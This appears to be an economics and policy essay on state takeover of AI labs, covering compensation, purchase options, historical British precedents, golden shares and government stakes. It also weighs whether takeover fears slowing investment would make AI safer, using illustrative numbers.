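People who buy shares after a threat becomes public may have a weaker claim to full payment. The legal scholar Frank Michelman argued in 1967 that compensating such a buyer would be like refunding a losing lottery ticket. If a lab would be worth $100 billion without the threat and there is a 30% chance of an uncompensated takeover, buyers should pay only $70 billion for it. Those who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 knew about the Pentagon dispute and the Sanders bill. But the discount does not protect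 people who owned the lab when the threat appeared. The lab also raises less money from each new share, so refusing to compensate later buyers can still reduce investment.

A government that wanted to keep using a lab's assets after a takeover could calculate compensation in two parts. The first would value the existing business at its average share price over several months before the first official threat, so officials could not lower it by threatening the lab. The second would cover what the lab later spent on data centers and other assets that would remain usable after the takeover, minus depreciation. This would keep the lab investing, but the lab might still overspend on whatever qualified for reimbursement, so someone would have to check that the spending was useful.

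## Agreeing the takeover terms in advance

A government that may one day want to buy an AI lab could agree on the terms now. A state call option gives the state the right, but not the duty, to buy a firm at a fixed price or one set by an agreed formula. Under some conditions, such an option removes the underinvestment that the threat of a takeover causes.

### How an option can restore investment

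The idea comes from work on private firms. In 1991 Joel Demski and David Sappington studied an owner who can see that a worker is neglecting the business but cannot prove it in court. They showed that the owner can solve this by holding the right to make the worker buy the business at a price fixed beforehand. The worker takes care because otherwise he has to pay full price for a business he has damaged.

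Nöldeke and Schmidt (1998), in *Sequential Investments and Options to Own*, analyze the opposite case, in which one party owns the firm and the other may buy it. Their example is Arcor, a German telephone company that began in 1997. The national railway held 50.2% of the shares and was to lay cable along its tracks. A group that included Mannesmann and AT&T had the option to raise its stake to 74.9% in 1999 at a price fixed at the start. The more the railway invested, the more attractive this option would be to the group.

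Suppose a lab builds a system that the state could adapt for defense. If the lab invests $K billion, the system is worth $20√K billion to the state, after the cost of adapting it, and half that to the lab alone. The state has an option to buy it for $200 billion.

| Lab invests | Value to the state | State buys at 200? | Lab's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 180 | No | 9 |
| 100 | 200 | Yes | 100 |
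| 121 | 220 | Yes | 79 |

The lab does best by investing 100, because if it invests less, it keeps a system it can hardly use, and if it invests more, the price does not rise. This amount is also best for the two sides together. The state gains nothing from the purchase at this price, but the lab could share the gain by paying the state a fee when they sign the agreement. The fee would not change how much the lab invests.

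In 2000, Aaron Edlin and Benjamin Hermalin objected that renegotiation can undo such a contract. Suppose the state has to decide whether to exercise its option before it starts adapting the system. It can let the option lapse and then offer $150 billion, halfway between what the system is worth to the lab and to the state. A lab that expects this invests only about 56, and in this example changing the option price would not help.

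Nöldeke and Schmidt's solution is to let the state decide last, after it has spent its own money adapting the system. Refusing to buy would then waste that money, so the lab can ignore a threat to refuse. Lyon and Rasmusen (2004), in *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*, also defend options that belong to the buyer, and argue that earlier models gave too much weight to a buyer's threats to act inefficiently.

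Experiments give some support to agreeing terms in advance. In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz tested 490 people in a setting where theory predicted that renegotiation would make contracts useless. Option contracts still raised investment significantly compared with no contract. People may treat the agreed price as a fair reference point and resent attempts to change it, though a government under political pressure might care less about fairness than laboratory volunteers do.

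Orders to supply a product may need a different contract. In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995), the seller decides whether to deliver, and the contract fixes one payment for delivery and another for refusal. This also leads to efficient investment, as long as a court can check whether the seller delivered. A contract like this between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have fixed the financial consequences of refusing a use of Claude, instead of letting officials decide the penalty.

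### Four ways to set the price

The price formula affects what a lab does just before the option date. Suppose the state is certain to buy at the end of the year. The lab can spend $1 billion on a data center that opens next year or on safety research, and either would bring in $1.5 billion later. It records the data center as an asset and the research as an expense.

| Price | Change in the price if the lab builds the data center | Change if it funds the research |
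|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | None | None |
| 25 times average profit over three years | Almost none | Falls by $8.3 billion |
| Refund of cost | Rises by $1 billion | Rises by $1 billion, if the rule covers research |
| Independent valuation | Rises by up to $1.5 billion | Rises by whatever the valuer recognizes |

Under a fixed price, the lab stops spending on anything whose benefits come after the sale. A price based on a multiple of profit is worse for safety. The formula multiplies average profit over three years by 25, so each dollar spent on safety research in those years lowers the price by about $8.33. Even if the chance of a purchase is only 30%, $1 billion of research lowers the expected payment by $2.5 billion. Averaging profits over ten years instead of three would cut this loss by 70%, but the lab would still gain by postponing safety work.

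A refund brings back the problem of overinvestment. Independent valuation works best if the valuer can recognize good research. If the valuer counts only 40% of what the research is worth, the lab gets back $0.6 billion for each $1 billion it spends, so it doesn't fund the research.

A fixed price also works badly when a firm's future value is uncertain. Suppose a lab has an equal chance of being worth nothing or $2 trillion, and the state may buy it for $1.2 trillion. The state buys only if the lab succeeds, so the owners expect $600 billion instead of $1 trillion. The state could pay them the $400 billion difference at the start, but they would still gain nothing from making a successful lab worth more than $1.2 trillion. Nöldeke and Schmidt prove that their option works under uncertainty only if the uncertainty is small, and for a leading AI lab it is very large.

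The firm could also hold the option. *Property Rights* (2023) finds that the best menu of rights over a resource needs at most two types, including an option to take control by paying a price fixed in advance. For example, the state could take control of a very dangerous model unless the lab paid a set fee to keep it. This resembles Hermalin's buy-back rule, but officials could not raise the price after seeing how much the owners wanted the model.

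### Purchase clauses in Victorian Britain

Victorian Britain wrote purchase options into law for three new industries, with a different price formula for railways than for the other two. The first option, in the *Railway Regulation Act, 1844*, let the state buy any new railway after 21 years for 25 times its average yearly profit over the previous three years, according to the text in the Irish Statute Book. A railway that had cost £1 million and earned 10% a year would have sold for £2.5 million. If profits were below 10%, the company could ask arbitrators to raise the price to reflect its prospects. The Act exempted existing lines. If the state wanted only a branch, the owners could insist that it buy the whole railway.

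The clause did not deter investors. Over the next three years, Parliament authorized thousands of miles of new line in a boom known as the railway mania. This is weak evidence about options in general, because the price was generous and investors in a mania may not have been thinking as far ahead as the 1860s. The Act also left the decision to buy to later parliaments and barred the government from giving notice of a purchase until Parliament had provided the money. No government ever used the option, and when the state took the railways in 1948, it used a new law with a different formula.

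The *Tramways Act 1870* was much harsher. After 21 years, and every seven years after that, a local authority could buy a tramway at its "then value", without paying anything for past or future profits or for the sale being compulsory. In 1894 the House of Lords, as the highest court, ruled that "then value" meant the cost of building the line minus wear. Some historians blame the clause for the slow arrival of electric trams, because many companies were close to the end of their 21 years when the technology became practical.

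The Electric Lighting Act 1882 applied nearly the same terms to electricity, because Parliament wanted to avoid another monopoly like the gas companies. Hansard's record of the Lords debate includes an 1879 committee's advice that a private monopoly should last only long enough to reward the company, after which the town could buy the equipment "on easy terms". Critics said the price valued the equipment as scrap metal.

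Suppose a generator costs £100,000, earns £15,000 a year and has a second-hand value of £20,000. Ignoring interest, a company that expects to be paid only the second-hand value at takeover will not install the generator in the last five years before the option date, because it would get back at most £95,000. A later option date only postpones this problem.

Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. In London, however, the Board of Trade counted the 42 years from the same date for every company. An MP complained in 1895, according to Hansard, that new companies would have less time than the law provided. A single option date for the whole AI industry would also give the newest labs the least time to recover their investment.

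### Did the clause slow electric lighting?

Many historians have blamed the 1882 Act for Britain's late start in electricity. The timing fits this view, since a wave of new supply companies sold shares from 1887, when investors expected Parliament to relax the law. In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) report that no company was supplying electricity under the Act's terms in 1884, and that many of the later companies had been waiting for the change.

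But they put most of the blame on a stock market crash. In 1882 investors put £2.2 million into 39 electrical ventures, and Anglo-American Brush and its licensees sold about half of the shares. That August, Brush paid out the cash it had collected from its licensees as a special dividend instead of improving its equipment. In December it asked shareholders for more money. Its shares collapsed, and for years afterwards hardly any electrical company could raise funds. Even *A Plea for Liberty*, an 1891 book of essays against socialism, called the boom years "the harvest of the patentee and the company-promoter".

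A third explanation is that gas was too cheap. Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* compares the prices of gas and electric lighting. *Shorting the Future?* (2020), an earlier article by Kennedy and Delargy, found that neither regulation nor gas perceptibly affected the industry's launch in 1882. It also notes that Germany later considered 21 years long enough. By 2025 Kennedy and Delargy had concluded that the Act did hold back investment, although enterprising companies found ways around it.

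One way was to hang cables over roofs, which needed no permission from the town to dig up streets. The Liverpool Electric Supply Company started like this in 1883. It later accepted a purchase option, but at a going-concern price, which included the value of its profits. It was still raising money from shareholders in 1894, two years before the city bought it for £405,000, compared with the £250,000 face value of its shares.

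Of the 17 electricity companies that towns bought before 1914, only one was forced to sell. Investors in the 14 that had not already failed earned about 11% a year on average, so Kennedy and Delargy call the early fears of compulsory purchase "badly misguided". This is good evidence that towns usually paid fairly, but weaker evidence about the fears of the 1880s, because it leaves out companies that the clause stopped anyone from founding, and most of these purchases followed the 1888 reform. The crash and the Act also came within months of each other, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The clause probably did some harm, but it was not the main reason for the delay.

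### Golden shares

A state that wants to control only a few decisions may not need an option on the whole firm. A golden share gives it a veto over specified decisions but little or no claim on profits. The British government kept such shares in many companies it privatized in the 1980s, including British Telecom, Rolls-Royce, Jaguar and the airport operator BAA. It did not always use them, and in 1989 it gave up its share in Jaguar early and let Ford buy the company.

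The European Court of Justice later struck down several golden shares because they discouraged investors from other countries. France's veto over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine had no precise criteria, and the court rejected it in 2002. The court also rejected Britain's share in BAA in 2003, but it had accepted a Belgian veto over energy networks in 2002. Belgian ministers had to act within a fixed time, give specific reasons and defend their decision in court if the company challenged it. These rulings do not bind the United States, but the Belgian conditions would make a veto over an AI lab much easier for investors to price.

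The United States took a golden share in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. The share lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad and cutting investments that Nippon Steel had promised. Officials had justified the veto on national security grounds, but that September the administration reportedly cited the share when it objected to US Steel's plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. US Steel dropped the plan, protecting jobs at the plant.

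For an AI lab, a narrow golden share might let the government veto only the transfer of model weights abroad or the sale of the company to a foreign buyer. Most owners would lose little from those limits. A veto over every model release would be closer to a permanent version of the June export order, and investors would have to guess how each new administration would use it.

### Washington's stakes and the 5% proposal

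Since 2025 the US government has also bought ordinary shares. By November 2026 it had stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). The best known is a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, bought for $8.9 billion, much of which came from grants already promised to the company. The deal includes a small state call option, which lets the government buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories within five years.

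In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Altman's stated aim was for Americans to share in the gains from AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) mentions other possible motives, such as winning government contracts or President Trump's goodwill.

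Giving up 5% for certain affects investment differently from a 5% chance of losing everything, as the firm from the earlier numerical example shows.

| Claim on the firm | Investment | Owners' expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| State holds 5% of the shares | 100 | 95 |
| 5% chance of takeover without compensation | 90 | 90 |

A state that owns 5% of the shares also bears 5% of the cost of each new project, so every project that was worth doing before still is. The exception is when the firm owes the state matching shares, as under the Sanders bill. But in a takeover without compensation, the owners have already paid the whole cost of each project when the state takes the firm.

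A small state stake can therefore be a cheap substitute for a takeover if it makes a takeover less likely. Owners who see a 30% risk of takeover would gain from giving up a 5% stake if this lowered the risk to 28%. If giving up the stake instead raised the risk from 10% to 15%, their expected profit would fall from 81 to 69.

Kalash (2026) suggests in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a small government stake could act as "political insurance" and cost a lab less than punitive regulation or a breakup. But a government that owns part of a lab may be reluctant to investigate it. Kalash wants a separate public fund to hold the shares, with few or no voting rights, and wants the lab to remain subject to competition, liability and safety law.

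These conditions would also help show whether a stake was a first step toward control. Non-voting shares held in an independent fund would give officials little means of gaining control. A stake looks more like a first step if the ministry that regulates the lab holds it, or if it comes with board seats and a right to buy more shares. Klaassen sees the current American stakes as bids for control with no plan for selling them. Intel's terms are more mixed, since the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

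A 5% government stake in a lab does little to deter officials from harming it. If an order destroyed $100 billion of the lab's value, the government would lose $5 billion as a shareholder, and it would still gain the other 95% by seizing the whole lab.

### Terms that adjust to success

The state is more tempted to seize a lab as the lab becomes more valuable. Oil contracts show one way to reduce that temptation. Suppose a barrel costs $20 to produce and the company pays the state a flat $30. At a price of $60, the company keeps $10. If the price rises to $120, the company keeps $70, which the state could gain by seizing the field. If the contract instead gave the state 75% of the profit, the company would still keep $10 at the lower price but only $25 at the higher one.

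Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, found this pattern in real contracts. A flat payment protects the state from swings in the oil price, and companies offered more of this protection to countries that would lose more by expropriating. Countries and companies choose their contracts, so other differences between them could explain part of the link.

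By this logic, a fixed 5% stake is a bad fit for an AI lab whose value might multiply. The lab could also give the state warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price, such as another 10% at a price that values the lab at $5 trillion. The state would then gain more if the lab did extremely well, without having to seize it. The owners would keep less of the gains, which would discourage some of the most ambitious projects, but perhaps less than the threat of losing the whole lab would.

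### Insurance and the right to sell to the state

Companies that invest abroad can insure against expropriation. The World Bank's insurance agency covers up to 90% of an equity investment, and the US government's development finance agency sells similar policies. Insurance from these agencies can also discourage a seizure, because a government that seizes an insured investment may damage its relations with the World Bank or the United States. An American lab that built a data center in a developing country might get this cover against the local government, but neither agency insures American companies against seizure by the US government.

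Private insurers could sell a lab a policy at home, but they usually cover only a few billion dollars per project. Most policies also exclude ordinary regulation that applies to everyone. A policy might therefore help with one data center, but it would not protect the value of a whole lab or cover the state taking control gradually.

Giving owners a right to sell to the state deals with gradual control more directly. British law already gives some homeowners a similar right. If a planned road or railway makes a house hard to sell, the owner can require the public authority to buy it at the price it would have fetched without the plan.

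Suppose that whenever an order halted a lab's main product for more than 90 days, the owners could sell the lab to the state for 80% of its average value over the six months before the order. If the order cut the lab's value from $500 billion to $300 billion, they would sell for $400 billion. If it cut the value only to $450 billion, they would keep the lab and bear the loss. Officials who wanted control without paying for it would have to keep their orders short or mild. As in Demski and Sappington's model, the right to sell could restrain officials even if the owners never used it.

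The June order, which lasted 18 days, would not have triggered this right. A shorter limit would protect owners better but would make officials hesitate to stop a dangerous model.

The takeover price should depend on the lab's recent value. If the owners could always sell to the state for $400 billion, they would have reason to provoke a takeover order when the lab was failing and worth only $100 billion. Kalash warns against letting public ownership become a bailout, and a right to sell at a fixed price would make that more likely.

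### What makes the terms hold

A later legislature can repeal any of these terms if they exist only in a statute. A contract with the US government is harder to escape. In 1989 Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings associations in return for taking over failing rivals. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but that ruling took seven years. In a 1935 case, the same court found that Congress had wrongly cancelled a promise to repay government bonds in gold, but it awarded the bondholder nothing because he had not shown a loss.

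As with the cash fund for staff, a trustee could hold part of the option price and release it to the owners if officials took control. But a $100 billion deposit would cost the government about $4 billion a year in interest if it borrowed the money at 4%. The 1844 Act instead required Parliament to provide the money before anyone could give notice. That rule cost nothing, but a later parliament could have repealed it.

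The state is also more likely to keep terms that stay close to the firm's value. If a lab became worth $5 trillion and the state could buy it for $500 billion, its owners would fight the sale in court and in Congress. If the lab became worth $50 billion, no legislature would willingly honor the owners' right to sell it for $400 billion. A fixed price gives the best incentives in Nöldeke and Schmidt's model, but in an industry that changes this fast, one side would soon want to break the agreement. A formula based on recent value gives weaker incentives, but both sides have less to gain by abandoning it.

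## Whether lower investment makes AI safer

Compensation and terms agreed in advance can restore the investment that fear of a takeover would discourage, but people who think AI is advancing too fast may not want it restored.

### The case for deterring investment

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders warns that AI smarter than people could come to act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". His bill would give the government a say over the labs only after it passed, but the prospect of its passing could slow AI sooner by deterring investors.

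Lower investment could make AI safer by giving safety research and lawmaking more time. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to the equal of a country full of geniuses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the companies' race for customers and investors' cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes. If money were scarcer, every lab could afford fewer chips and experiments, which could slow development without requiring officials to judge which models were dangerous.

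Delay also has drawbacks, because safe and very capable AI could cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 0.75% of people die each year, and in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of a civilization-ending disaster unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that. But his calculation assumes an ideal slowdown that stops everyone and has no side effects, and fear of a state takeover would have many side effects.

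### The case against it

Fear of a takeover could change who builds AI and how carefully, as well as how fast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can raise standards across the industry. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. A threat that weakened the most careful lab would reduce this influence, and the Pentagon has already made one such threat over Anthropic's safeguards.

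Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that even its standards are far too low. Amodei accepts that a company can still influence others when it isn't in the lead, though less strongly, so Anthropic would lose some but not all of its influence on the industry if it fell behind.

R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would stop labs from reinvesting and give China the lead. Labs might also speed up to earn what they can before a takeover.

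### When total risk rises or falls

Much of this disagreement is about how much work on AI capabilities would stop, how much safety work would stop with it, and whether someone else would do the work instead.

Suppose the leading labs will reach a dangerous level of capability in three years. They spend $10 billion a year on safety, or $30 billion by then, and the chance of disaster is 20%. Each $1 billion added to safety spending lowers that chance by half a percentage point, and each $1 billion cut raises it by the same amount. Each extra year lowers it by two points, because lawmakers and slower research have time to catch up. Suppose also that rivals who take over work the labs drop do no safety work.

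| What happens | Labs' capability spending | Labs' safety spending | Lost capability work done by rivals | Years until the dangerous level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover threat | Unchanged | Unchanged | None | 3 | 20% |
| All spending falls equally | −25% | −25% | None | 4 | 18% |
| Safety spending falls most | −10% | −36% | None | 3.3 | 24% |
| Rivals fill the gap | −25% | −25% | All | 3 | 24% |
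| Labs rush | +20% | −20% | None | 2.5 | 26% |
| Labs try to prevent an accident that would trigger a takeover | −10% | +20% | None | 3.3 | 14% |
| The law limits only capability work | −25% | Unchanged | None | 4 | 13% |

An equal cut helps only a little, and only because the labs take a year longer to reach the dangerous level. They spend less on safety each year but over a longer period, so the total by then is still $30 billion.

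Safety spending falls most in the case based on the earlier example of a single firm facing a 30% risk of takeover. The slowdown gains four months, but the labs do $8.7 billion less safety work. For the chance of disaster to stay at 20%, an extra year would have to lower it by 13 percentage points instead of two. If the slowdown is 10% and an extra year still lowers the chance of disaster by two points, that chance falls only if safety spending drops by less than about 14%.

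A slowdown at the leading labs does not necessarily make AI safer, because the benefit can disappear even if rivals take up only a minority of the lost capability work. In an example with invented numbers, if all spending at the leading labs falls by 25%, the chance of disaster rises once rivals do more than about 29% of that work.

### How much time it would buy

Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a lab that could afford only half as many chips would reach the same level about eight months later. If the leader stopped, a developer with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years. Carlsmith notes that methods would probably improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, which would lengthen the delay. But methods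 could improve faster as AI does more of the research.

Spending on data centers kept rising in 2026, so there was no sign that fear of a takeover had cut the labs' computing power by anything close to half.

The effect also depends on which work slows down. On November 30 Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company's other research continues in the meantime. Partly for that reason, a model from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, implies that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

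Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new model to help develop the next. Lifland expects this to do more if the company keeps it up while AI increasingly speeds its own development. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide ranges.

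A takeover threat that delayed one training run by a few weeks would therefore probably do very little to make AI safer. A lasting fall in spending on chips would matter more, but it would slow both useful and dangerous work.

### Whether rivals would catch up

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Other estimates are similar. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American think tank's report, gives three to twelve months. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one) could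 leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Suppose the American lead is seven months and fear of a takeover slows American labs by 10%, while Chinese developers keep their present pace. The lead then shrinks by 1.2 months a year and lasts almost six years. If American labs slow by 25%, the lead lasts a little over two years.

Chinese developers might also slow down if American investment fell, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that American researchers discovered. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American labs stopped completely. It also warns that the labs cannot yet keep out foreign government spies, so racing ahead might give China a better model to steal. R Street's warning about losing the lead is therefore more convincing for a deep, lasting fall in American investment than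 for a modest one.

Less closely supervised developers could benefit too. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards. According to Huxiu's summary, Chinese models can cost as little as a seventeenth as much as comparable American ones. If the leading American labs had less money to improve their products or cut prices, more customers might switch to these models.

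### Whether state money would replace private money

A government that deterred private investors might increase its own spending on AI. The British state, for example, planned a huge expansion of the steel industry a few years after taking it over. If officials took over an AI lab to beat China, total investment could fall before the takeover, while investors waited for it, and rise above its old level afterwards.

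In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a national project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Based on their own judgment, they rate the project's risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control of AI as high, though they expect it to reduce misuse by criminals and terrorists. They also rate the risk of losing control as high under light regulation like today's, so they do not think state ownership would solve the problem they worry about most. They want an international halt to dangerous AI development.

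Partial ownership could also give the state a reason to keep AI growing. Sanders's office expects his fund to pay out 5% of its value each year, which would give everyone in America more than $1,000. If a safety rule lowered the value of the shares by 20%, each payment would fall by about $200. R Street argues that a president would want companies to perform well enough to deliver the promised payments, especially before an election. The bill would let the directors put public safety first, but voters would notice a smaller payment more readily than a disaster that the rule had prevented.

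R Street also objects that Sanders seems to want to block the growth his fund depends on. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe. That bill would slow AI more directly than the prospect of public ownership would, though it would also stop data centers that only run existing models.

### When the delay comes and how labs use it

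A delay helps more when researchers can use the time to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show how more capable ones might deceive people or escape control. He now believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spend the time on alignment.

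The AI Futures Project also thinks that time is most valuable late in the process, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. But it sees some reasons to start early, such as learning how to enforce limits. Its members' median forecasts for fully automating software engineering range from 2027 to 2030.

A slowdown caused by fear of a takeover is hard to time. An investor who gets scared today may cancel a data center that would have opened in two or three years, so the slowdown could come too late to matter. A revenue threshold for takeover of $200 million would discourage many companies whose work is nowhere near dangerous. A capability threshold would be better timed, because labs would have the most reason to hesitate just before crossing it, unless the threshold started a rush.

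Lower investment has one advantage over a pause in training. If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they can use all of them at once when it ends, and AI may then advance very quickly. The AI Futures Project calls this unused computing power "dry tinder". Labs that fear a takeover would not buy the chips. If an election removed the threat, investment could recover, but new data centers would take time to build.

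### Limits aimed at dangerous work

A government can stop a lab from training a dangerous model without owning the lab. Carlsmith suggests licensing, in which a company would have to convince an independent regulator that its next step was safe. He compares this to aviation, where the regulator certifies aircraft without building any. Amodei similarly wants the government to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety has not improved to match.

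The AI Futures Project suggests making labs use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Labs could still earn money from their existing models. They would have to publish most of the safety research, so a company that disguised capability research as safety work would be giving it to its competitors. Another option would be to bar labs from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research.

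IFP proposes a limit that would apply only if the automation of AI research crossed a dangerous threshold. Labs would then have an incentive to move computing power and staff into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Fear of a takeover cannot create the same incentive, because it affects every investment a lab hopes to profit from later.

Direct limits may also be easier to extend abroad. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country wins the race, 60% if it lets its rival win, and 10% if neither races. Each country may then prefer to race if the other races and hold back if the other holds back. A verifiable American limit would give China something to match. A fall in American investment would be much less reassuring, because it could reverse as soon as investors felt safer from a takeover.

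Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because inspectors can find large data centers but, as Carlsmith points out, would struggle to detect secret research into better methods. He also worries that enforcing a worldwide limit could concentrate too much power in one government or project.

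Limits within one country have problems too. Regulators may misjudge a model's risk, and officials could use a risk assessment to punish a company they dislike. The AI Futures Project considers a fixed rule on computing power harder to abuse, because it would apply equally to every leading lab. Any license that officials could change at will would also discourage investment, as utilities have found. These problems justify writing the rules narrowly, but they do not make fear of a takeover a better way to slow AI development. Unless that fear makes labs more careful about accidents, it gives them less reason to pay for safety research and still leaves them free to train a dangerous model.

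The state could reserve takeover as a penalty for breaking the limits. Suppose the law let it take over a lab only if a court found that the lab had secretly trained a prohibited model. Owners who obeyed the law and trusted the court would have little reason to cut investment or safety spending, while those who cheated would risk losing their company.
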